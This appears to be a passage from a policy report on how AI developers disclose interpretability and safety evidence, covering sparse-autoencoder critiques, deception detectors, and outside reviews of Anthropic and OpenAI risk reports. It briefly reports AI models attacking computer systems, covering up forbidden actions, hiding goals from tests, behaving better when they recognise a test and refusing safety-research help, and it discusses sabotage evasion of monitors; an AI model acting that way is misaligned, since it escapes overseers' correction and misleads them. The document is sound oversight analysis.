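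A combined reason also makes secrecy hard to challenge. If a critic pointed out that naming the chips used to train GPT-4 would not help a criminal, OpenAI could answer that the information is commercially sensitive. If another critic said that a three-year-old number has lost its commercial value, OpenAI could cite safety instead. Neither critic can make progress until the company gives a reason for each item it withholds. Anthropic's explanation for what it left out of the Claude 3 Sonnet study has the same defect.

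The GPT-4 report allowed for telling outside experts more than the public. It said OpenAI planned to give further technical details to third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

### What it costs to publish

Preparing results takes time and money even when a developer has nothing to hide. Some rough estimates show that the amounts vary greatly between tasks.

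| Task | Rough cost | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|
| Train a transcoder on an open model so that outsiders can test the method | 210 H100-hours (about $630) for Gemma 2 2B; 3,844 (about $11,500) for Gemma 2 9B | Use one that someone has already released |
| Check sample passages for private or copyrighted text | About 17 hours for 100 features; about 2 million hours for 12 million features | Filter automatically; use text from public datasets |
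| Build a viewer | Engineering time | Adapt published code, or release plain data files |
| Write the paper | Researchers' time, often the scarcest resource | Publish a short note |
| Legal review | Grows with the number of separate decisions | Agree in advance which kinds of item are safe to publish |
| Count the attempts | Seconds per attempt, if the team keeps a log | None needed |

The chip-hours are Ameisen and colleagues' published estimates, and the dollar figures assume a rental price of $3 an hour. The reading times assume 20 passages per feature, at half a minute each.

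Most of the cost of training a dictionary or transcoder, apparently the largest item, is a cost of doing the research rather than publishing it. A developer that reports features from its closed model has already paid to find them and doesn't need to train anything again to publish the results. The Gemma figures matter if the developer wants to supply an open counterpart, and a company that trains frontier models can easily afford either amount. The staff time needed to get the training working may cost more than the chips.

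The work of checking the passages is a better reason to withhold results. Nobody could read samples for all of the roughly 12 million features active in the largest Sonnet autoencoder, so a developer can reasonably refuse to publish the whole catalogue until it trusts an automatic filter. But one person could check the hundred features discussed in a paper in about two days, so the work doesn't justify withholding those. Using texts from open datasets, as Lindsey and colleagues did, avoids much of the privacy problem but not the copyright one, because text in a public dataset can still be under copyright.

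Viewers are helpful but optional. A researcher who wants to check a number would often be content with a spreadsheet.

Legal review may affect what developers publish more than its cost would suggest. Lawyers can approve removing a whole category, such as everything about architecture, faster than they can review each item in it, so a busy team may withhold harmless details along with sensitive ones. This is an inference about incentives, since developers do not publish accounts of their legal reviews.

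### Rough reports and competing work

Anthropic's interpretability team already has a way to publish with little preparation. In the June issue of its informal notes, *Circuits Updates* (2026), the team shares early results and minor points that it is unlikely ever to turn into a paper. It asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The team made the same request in the May issue, which included a post on predicting which features will change a model's behavior when researchers alter them.

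Informal notes are especially suited to disappointing results, because researchers have little incentive to spend months polishing a report of a failure. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in a blog post that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and that it was giving research on them lower priority. Trade-secret law can protect this kind of negative know-how, but the company published it anyway. In a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team described a wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it could solve more directly.

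Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, which shows what else its researchers could do with the time that publication takes. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has put significant effort into finding out why Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. It is also developing ways to monitor activations, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

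Investigating why a model broke into a company's computers should come before building an attractive website for last year's features. But the team does not announce in the update that it will publish less. Lindsey lists clear public communication about the causes of misalignment among the growing needs, which makes reporting part of the urgent work. The move towards monitoring activations also gives outsiders more reason to ask for evidence, since they will learn less from a model's written reasoning if more of its thinking happens internally.

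A team that publishes in an informal format should still report the number of attempts. The software that draws attribution graphs can log each run, and a researcher can mark the result as clear, unclear or abandoned. Reconstructing this record a year later from notebooks and memory could take weeks, so the team has to count from the start of the project. It also needs a rule for what counts as an attempt, because researchers run some prompts only to see whether the software works. Several rules would be reasonable, as long as the team states which one it used.

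Suppose a team studies 40 prompts, gets a clear graph for 10 of them and has time to write up three. If it publishes the three graphs and adds that 10 of 40 were clear, the report is incomplete but fair. Leaving out the count would mislead readers and save the team only one sentence. A team that kept no log can say so, also in one sentence. A shortage of time can excuse rough diagrams, a missing viewer or a long delay, but not a selection that makes the method look more reliable than it was.

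## What goes wrong when nobody outside can check a safety claim?

If nothing readers could observe would count against a safety claim, they have no way to adjust for its flaws as they can for those of a rough diagram or a late report.

### "We found no sign of deception"

A claim is *unfalsifiable* if no possible observation could count against it. Claims about a closed model's internals are falsifiable in principle, since anyone with the weights could test them. They become unfalsifiable in practice when only the developer's employees can test them.

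Suppose a developer announces that it looked inside its model and found no sign of deception, and a customer later catches the model lying about whether it ran a test. The developer can reply that it described only what its researchers found, that the customer used a different version, or that the model was confused rather than deceptive. Any of these might be true, but if the announcement fits anything customers might see, it gave them almost no idea what to expect.

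Now suppose the developer had published more detail (the numbers are invented). Its researchers ran a deception detector on 5,000 transcripts of coding tasks from a named version of the model. They set the threshold so that the detector flags about 1% of honest transcripts. It flagged 50 transcripts, and reviewers read them all and found no deception. At the same threshold, the detector flagged 70% of transcripts from models the researchers had trained to deceive.

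If a fraction p of the model's transcripts are deceptive, the chance that the detector catches none of them is:

(1 − 0.7·p)^5000

This chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.086%, or one transcript in 1,170. With a catch rate of 10%, the same clean result would rule out only rates above about 0.6%, or one in 167. If the catch rate is unknown, the result rules out nothing, because a detector that never catches anything also produces clean results. The threshold matters for a similar reason, since a developer could raise it until the detector flagged nothing.

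Outsiders still couldn't rerun this test, but they could collect their own coding transcripts from the same version. If they found deception in one of every hundred, that would mean either that the catch rate for planted deception doesn't apply to natural deception or that something else in the report is wrong. They could also build the same detector for an open model and see whether 70% is plausible.

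Developers can measure how well their deception detectors work. In a 2024 research note, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic reported how well its detectors worked on research models with planted backdoors, and cautioned that deception that arises naturally might look different inside a model.

### Ten successes out of how many?

A developer that publishes ten convincing attribution graphs might have tried 40 prompts, a success rate of 25%, or 4,000, a success rate of 0.25%. Readers can't tell which from the graphs alone. Anthropic disclosed its success rate, reporting that it gained useful insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

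The number of attempts also affects whether the ten graphs are evidence of anything. Suppose a meaningless graph looks convincing by luck once in 400 times. With 40 prompts, luck alone would produce an average of 0.1 convincing graphs, so ten would be very strong evidence that the method works. With 4,000 prompts, luck alone would produce an average of ten, so finding ten would not be evidence that the method works.

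Experiments that alter the model make lucky successes rarer, because a meaningless graph will seldom predict what an alteration does. One carefully tested graph can therefore show that a mechanism occurs at least once, no matter how many earlier attempts failed. But a developer that wants to use the method to monitor a model needs to know how often it succeeds. If the success rate were 0.25%, the developer would have no explanation for 399 of every 400 prompts.

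Researchers can also choose which settings to report. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on how well Gemma 2 2B judges whether a film review is positive. The method under test improved the score by 37.19 points with one wording of the prompt and by 2.96 with another. Anyone who tried both wordings and published only the first result would have written nothing false. Readers know about the second result because the researchers reported it, and they can test other wordings themselves because Gemma is open.

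### What outside checks changed on open models

Research on sparse autoencoders shows what outside checking can do. Anthropic and OpenAI used the method on closed models, and other researchers then tested it on open ones. Some of those tests undermined earlier conclusions, and later tests corrected some of the criticisms.

Researchers often test whether a model's features are readable by having a language model label each feature, then scoring how well the label predicts when the feature is active. In 2023 Anthropic found that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on the open Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the weights with random numbers, trained autoencoders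 on both the real and the randomised models, and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. The trained models scored better at the smallest sizes, but at the largest sizes the two sets of scores often overlapped. A control that fed the model noise instead of words scored near chance.

A good average score therefore doesn't show that a model learned the concepts in the labels. But features from randomised models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. In a follow-up experiment, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found only slight similarity between the features of a trained and a randomised Pythia model. The result casts much more doubt on average scores than on features like Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to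 the bridge in several languages.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. Working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, they kept each feature close to a random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These constrained autoencoders did about as well as normal ones on the readability of their features (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). But a cosine similarity of 0.8 still allows some learning. When they froze the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the editing score fell from over 0.7 to about 0.6 in another.

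Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Readers therefore can't work out how many features are real from a variance figure such as the 65% that Anthropic reported for Sonnet. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders in general.

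An edit that successfully changes a model's answer may not reveal how the model normally reaches that answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Makelov and colleagues, in which altering a direction changed a model's answer through a pathway the model had not been using.

#### Do the same features come back?

If features are real parts of a model, two autoencoders trained on it should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the open model Llama 3 8B, varying only the autoencoders' random starting weights. In one comparison, two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. An older autoencoder design produced more consistent features.

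An outsider asked nearly the same question about Claude 3 Sonnet. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* checked whether 22 safety-relevant features that Anthropic had listed for its smallest autoencoder had counterparts in the list for its largest. By the post's count, seven did and 15 did not. A commenter replied that Anthropic's lists were probably not exhaustive, and was 80% confident that a proper search would find at least some of the missing features. Nobody outside could do that search without Anthropic's support, so neither side could settle the question for Sonnet, whereas for Llama it has a numerical answer.

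#### Are features better than simple probes?

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples of a model's activations to detect something such as harmful intent. Training one takes much less compute than training an autoencoder. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that classifiers built from autoencoder features slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting misuse related to biology.

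In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoder probes with ordinary methods on 113 datasets, using Gemma 2 9B. As an engineer might, they picked the method that did best on a validation set and then measured its performance on fresh data, so they couldn't pick an autoencoder probe because it happened to do well on the final test. When they added autoencoder probes to five ordinary methods, they picked them for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The autoencoder probes did no better when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

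Kantamneni and colleagues then tried to explain why Anthropic had found an advantage for autoencoder probes. Their own probes had used only the last token of each text, and the autoencoder version won on 2.2% of datasets. Anthropic's probes had combined information from the whole text. When the researchers did the same on 60 datasets, the autoencoder's win rate rose to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text. A weak comparison might therefore explain Anthropic's result. Anthropic's dataset might also be one of the few on which autoencoders really are better, but the researchers couldn't check this because they didn't have it.

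A negative result that Google DeepMind's team published in March 2025 supports the same conclusion. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors of harmful intent for Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which included new kinds of *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, an ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. Detectors using a single autoencoder feature fit even the training data poorly. Those using about 20 features fit it well but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

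Smith and colleagues mention one advantage of autoencoders that these scores don't reflect. They had used the features to find that only the harmless prompts in an early dataset contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by looking for question marks. They fixed the data before comparing the methods, which probably helped the ordinary probe too.

#### A negative result that later work revised

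Researchers also use features for *steering*, or altering a model's activations so that it discusses a chosen topic or behaves in a chosen way. *AxBench* (2025) found that autoencoders steered much worse than simple alternatives and that plain prompting worked better still. It attributed the poor results partly to inaccurate feature labels.

Later studies supported that explanation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a model's input from features that influence its output, and recommends steering with the second kind. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled Gemma's features by comparing them with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Autoencoders then steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute and that *AxBench* had used as a reference, but still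 did worse than prompting. Randomly chosen features with the old labels performed about as badly as before, so better labels and selection probably account for most of the improvement.

The dispute continues with a 2026 test, cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, of making Llama answer in a chosen language. A simple direction computed from activations scored 84.5 and an autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the autoencoder as the cause. But anyone can rerun the test with matching layers, so outside checks can vindicate a method as well as discredit it. If *AxBench* had used a closed model and private features, its unfavourable finding would have been as hard to correct as Anthropic's favourable one about classifiers.

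### Does the case for open models condemn work by insiders?

In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues argued that outsiders cannot do mechanistic interpretability on closed models at all. They object that outsiders can't see the internal states, that versions change, and that the rest of the product obscures what the language model itself does. They want reviewers to be able to reject a paper that draws general conclusions from a closed model if it doesn't address these problems.

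The developer's own researchers can avoid all three problems. They can keep an exact copy of the version they studied, run it without the product's filters and hidden instructions, and record every activation. They also have an advantage over outsiders who study open models, because they have the training data and code. Michaelov and colleagues say that open weights are only sometimes enough for mechanistic work, since some questions also require the data or code.

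The argument therefore shows that readers can't tell sound insider work from unsound work by repeating it, not that insiders' methods are unsound or their conclusions wrong. One item on the paper's sample checklist for conferences is whether a system is "clearly identified, known to be stable, and available for external validation". The checklist covers only models that a paper's authors did not train, so it excludes Anthropic's studies of Claude. But external validation is still needed when the researchers work for the developer, and if anything more so, because they have an interest in the result.

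The checklist exempts existence proofs, which are claims that a model did something at least once. Lindsey and colleagues use the same term for their case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but those are harder for outsiders to check. Other customers may be able to reproduce a chatbot's surprising answer, or at least see a record of the conversation. No customer can see a circuit, so outsiders have to trust the people who measured it unless a reviewer with inside access, such as METR, has examined it.

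### Safety-washing

*Safety-washing* is presenting work as evidence that a system is safe when the work does not show that. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which means making a product look better for the environment than it is.

Ren and colleagues used the word more narrowly in *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper about benchmarks, to mean presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety. They gave each model a capability score based on its results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then measured how closely each safety benchmark tracked that score. Many tracked it closely, so a developer could raise its results on those benchmarks just by training a more capable model. The higher results might still reflect a real benefit, such as fewer false statements, but they would not be evidence that the developer's safety research had worked.

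Outsiders can often detect this narrower kind of safety-washing by running the benchmarks themselves and comparing models, but they usually can't when the evidence comes from inside a closed model. Suppose a developer claimed progress in understanding its new, larger model because the model's features were easier to label. Heap and colleagues found that labelling scores rose with size even in randomised Pythia models, which had learned nothing. Part of the developer's improvement might therefore come from size alone, and only a comparison with a randomised copy of its model would show how much.

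Neither definition requires dishonesty. A team can sincerely overrate its method, as many researchers apparently did with autoencoders. Safety-washing also depends on what a developer claims. A graph of how Claude finds the capital of Texas would be safety-washing if a company cited it as a reason to trust the model with dangerous information, but it isn't when Anthropic presents it as a case study.

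### What developers can fairly reply

Developers can point out that they have published unflattering results from inside their own models. OpenAI published a computing-power comparison for its GPT-4 autoencoder. Anthropic reported the number of dead features in its Sonnet autoencoder, and also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes seemed to suspect it was being tested without saying so. Google DeepMind published evidence against a method in which it had invested heavily.

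Unfavourable results that a company publishes about its own model deserve more trust than favourable ones, since it has little reason to invent bad news. They also show that its lawyers and managers let researchers publish some bad news. But the company might still publish a mildly awkward finding and withhold a worse one, and readers couldn't tell from the paper.

A second reply, that secrecy does not make a claim false, is correct, but whether readers should be suspicious depends on what is missing. In a 1981 paper, the economist Paul Milgrom showed why buyers may treat a seller's silence as bad news. A seller with good news gains by revealing it, so buyers assume that a silent one has something to hide. This reasoning works only if the seller has the information, can reveal it easily and has no other reason to keep it private. A developer does have another reason to keep a model's hidden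 dimension private, so readers should infer nothing about safety from its absence. A success rate meets all three conditions if the team kept count, so leaving it out justifies mild suspicion.

Developers can also argue that partial disclosure is better than silence, and the history of autoencoders supports them. Outsiders tested the method on Pythia, Gemma and Llama because Anthropic and OpenAI had described how it worked and what they thought it could do. Kantamneni and colleagues could challenge Anthropic's result on classifiers only because Anthropic had published it.

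This defence works better for research papers than for safety claims. Other scientists can treat an incomplete paper as a hypothesis and test it on an open model. A customer or regulator who reads that a model shows no internal sign of deception may act on that claim directly. If it is wrong, they would have been safer without it, because they would have stayed cautious.

### Would stricter demands reduce publication?

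A company may publish nothing if publishing a result exposes it to demands for more data. There is little direct evidence on how often this would happen with interpretability, but experience in other fields gives some guidance.

Medicine is the most encouraging case. Around 2000, researchers running large clinical trials in the United States began to register in advance which outcomes they would measure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin later examined large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. They found that 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome before 2000, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Researchers kept publishing even though far fewer of their results were favourable. Other changes in medicine may have contributed, and publicly funded researchers have less freedom to withhold results than a private company does.

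AI companies have had a mixed record of responding to voluntary requests for information. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the organisers asked companies to submit their own reports. It fell to about 40 in 2025, partly because the organisers had changed the questions. A legal requirement worked better in California, where xAI published a summary of its training data even while suing to overturn the law. But companies could not avoid that requirement by no longer publishing research papers.

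Conferences and journals have less influence. Anthropic published its main studies of Sonnet and Haiku on its own website, so a stricter checklist for reviewers would not have stopped publication or made Anthropic add anything.

The form of a disclosure requirement may matter more than its strictness. Smith and colleagues did not consider their negative results suitable for a paper, so a rule requiring finished papers might have kept some of those results private. The team could have met a requirement to state the sample sizes, the comparison method and the failures without extra work, because their post already included them.

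## Can a confidential reviewer stand in for public checking?

A developer that won't publish its evidence can still show it to an outsider who agrees to keep it secret. Readers then have to judge the reviewer instead of the evidence. Anthropic has done this several times with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR publishes detailed accounts of these reviews, including how much Anthropic restricted what METR could disclose.

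### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

The best worked examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's *sabotage risk reports*. In the reports, Anthropic argues that a Claude model is very unlikely to help cause a catastrophe by acting on its own, for instance by poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself outside the company. Anthropic removes some passages before publication but gives METR the full text.

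In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers applied four criteria to the removed passages:

1. *Scope*: what kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much of it?
2. *Justification*: does METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
3. *Balance*: do the redactions weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency?
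4. *Materiality*: does a removed passage bear on any point where METR substantially disagrees with the report?

The March 2026 report had five redactions, each marked with a footnote. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted the labels, although it noted that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR would have added "operational security". In all five cases, METR thought disclosure would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought Anthropic could release some of the information in one passage with little harm, but did not identify the passage.

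This verdict deserves some trust because METR was critical elsewhere in the same review. It was unsure about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals from the company's tests. It also criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

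In October 2025, METR had used the same criteria to review Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic had removed details of how it filters data, trains models and changes them between generations. METR found these redactions reasonable too, but its conclusions relied on some of the removed information. This included a confidential estimate of how much more *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that these should stay secret and asked Anthropic to summarise them. The public version then disclosed that Anthropic had shared an estimate of effective compute with METR.

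METR could not verify the estimate directly. On this point, readers were trusting METR, which was trusting Anthropic.

### Facts that never entered the report

During the Opus 4.6 review, METR asked Anthropic for more information on over two dozen points. In private correspondence, Anthropic shared various facts that do not appear in its report, and METR states that it did not review whether each of them should have been included. The four criteria cover only passages that Anthropic wrote into the report and then removed. A check of marked redactions therefore misses facts that never entered the report, because no footnote or black bar marks their absence.

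Some of these facts changed METR's assessment. Anthropic's report described Opus 4.6 as significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to. The evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model attempts a hidden harmful task during ordinary work while a monitor watches. Anthropic told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performs worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments.

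Other private facts both strengthened and weakened Anthropic's case. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward seeking power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had done a basic check of the unscanned tasks, and this and other details persuaded METR to downgrade a significant objection to a minor one. But after learning how training had changed since Opus 4.5, METR concluded that the changes might be too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one.

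Readers know about these exchanges because METR described them. Anthropic shared them willingly and let METR publish them, so it was not trying to hide them. Anthropic also revised its report after METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. But concerns about leakage, misuse or competition do not justify omitting that an experiment had problems. The developer's report should disclose those problems beside the result, so that people who read only that report will see them.

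A reviewer can look for unmarked omissions by asking the developer about them. In the 2025 pilot, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that Anthropic had shared everything it knew that was essential to judging the model's dangerous capabilities. METR asked that employees be able to read the company's answers, then sought to interview staff who had not seen them. By publication it had interviewed only one, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies.

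In its checklist answers, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A developer can therefore omit something important out of ignorance, and a persistent reviewer can help it discover the omission. However, the checklist answers remain unpublished, and the question was about what Anthropic had withheld from METR, not from the public.

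A later review shows that the number of redactions is a poor guide to whether a report's evidence is adequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic had requested no specific redactions. METR still judged that the evidence in the original version did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low, though it agreed with that conclusion on other grounds. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarizing a staff survey.

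### How closely did METR examine the interpretability evidence?

In its Opus 4.6 review, METR agreed with Anthropic's claim that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent bad goals, and rated the reasoning and information behind the claim as sufficient. Anthropic's support for the claim included "interpretability investigations", simulated scenarios, monitoring and external testing.

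METR's specific comments on the claim cover the model's personality training, SHADE-Arena, refusals to help with safety research, and the lack of a stated standard for how much misbehaviour would count against the claim. None of them concerns a feature, a detector or a catch rate, so readers can learn almost nothing from METR's agreement about whether the white-box tests could have found a bad goal.

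METR's main objection was that Opus 4.6 may behave better when it recognises a test, and white-box evidence might have helped with this. METR recommended investigating how common such awareness was and what effect it had, but its review does not discuss internal evidence, such as the unstated suspicion of being tested that Anthropic's researchers have reported.

In the 2025 pilot, METR considered experiments in which auditors tried to find traits that Anthropic had deliberately planted in models. It called the approach promising but thought the planted behaviours were so broad, common and easy to trigger that finding them was little indication of how likely auditors were to catch subtle ones. This is a useful criticism of a catch rate, and METR could make it using published papers.

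A confidential reviewer is well suited to questions with definite answers. A reviewer with access to the logs could confirm that Anthropic's researchers tried as many prompts as they reported, or that they studied the released version of a model. It is harder to judge whether a feature represents deception, and experts using the same data may disagree. The sparse autoencoder research described earlier improved because several groups tested it with different methods and corrected each other. A single reviewer in 2024 might well have approved the original evidence, because many researchers accepted the same measures at the time.

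Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar argument about the risk of losing control of AI. Auditors can confirm compliance when people agree on what to measure, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. On this view, talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because outsiders first need to see the evidence to work out what a good standard would be. Interpretability similarly lacks settled methods that an auditor could apply.

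### When the decisive evidence is secret

From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It published its review in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

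That reason again mixes competition with safety. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and defended them on both grounds. The reason is plausible for a training method that other laboratories could copy. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still cannot tell whether the reason holds for each missing item. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

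METR's access still gave the public information missing from Anthropic's own report. The public version of the August Risk Report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. A competitor could hardly have used the admission that the estimate might be too low, so Anthropic had no good reason to make the public claim more definite than the evidence.

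In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

| METR's review | What Anthropic redacted | Importance to METR's conclusions | Anthropic's control over METR's text |
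|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Relatively small passages, all marked | Material only for the compute estimates and details of Opus 4.1 | Publication review, which changed nothing |
| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Five marked passages | No large influence | General right of veto; METR reworded one minor point |
| November 2026, research acceleration | Most of the most informative evidence | Large, and disclosed | Right to redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

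The November case is the better guide to how confidential review works in hard cases. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it, so more readers would have been especially useful. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### The terms of late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reported on October 13 that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside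 their offices might carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time.

A third person told Reuters that a reviewer judging a model's risk can need information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property. The November review of Anthropic's research speed illustrates the problem. Employees who watch an evaluator might prevent a leak but might also discourage colleagues from speaking freely.

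According to the Reuters account summarised by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators publish until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms still learning how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports and said it usually removes confidential details and lets reviewers disclose large cuts.

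Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company said it cannot publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports. In March, Anthropic still had a general right to veto METR's review, and METR had said it wanted to end such rights.

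Employee-like access could help evaluators find omissions that a paper doesn't disclose, because they could search the company's internal records themselves. For example, they could check the total number of runs behind a reported rate by drawing runs at random from the server logs and seeing whether the published count included them. If the count left out 5% of the runs, a random sample of 60 would have about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of containing none of the missing ones. An evaluator could do this in a day or two and publish the result without revealing anything about the model.

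OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; METR; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI behaviour; and Goodfire, an interpretability company. They can publish independently within agreed scopes, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo negotiated "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

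Critics soon objected that the pilot fell short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with that pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

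Within weeks, Apollo used its right to speak. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that outside researchers feared the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The public learned of the dispute over the scope while the pilot was still running, so if Apollo later reports that it found no scheming, readers will know to ask how much of the training it saw.

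### Dependence on the developer

Both companies choose their own reviewers and decide what those reviewers may see. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers that a bank cannot withdraw.

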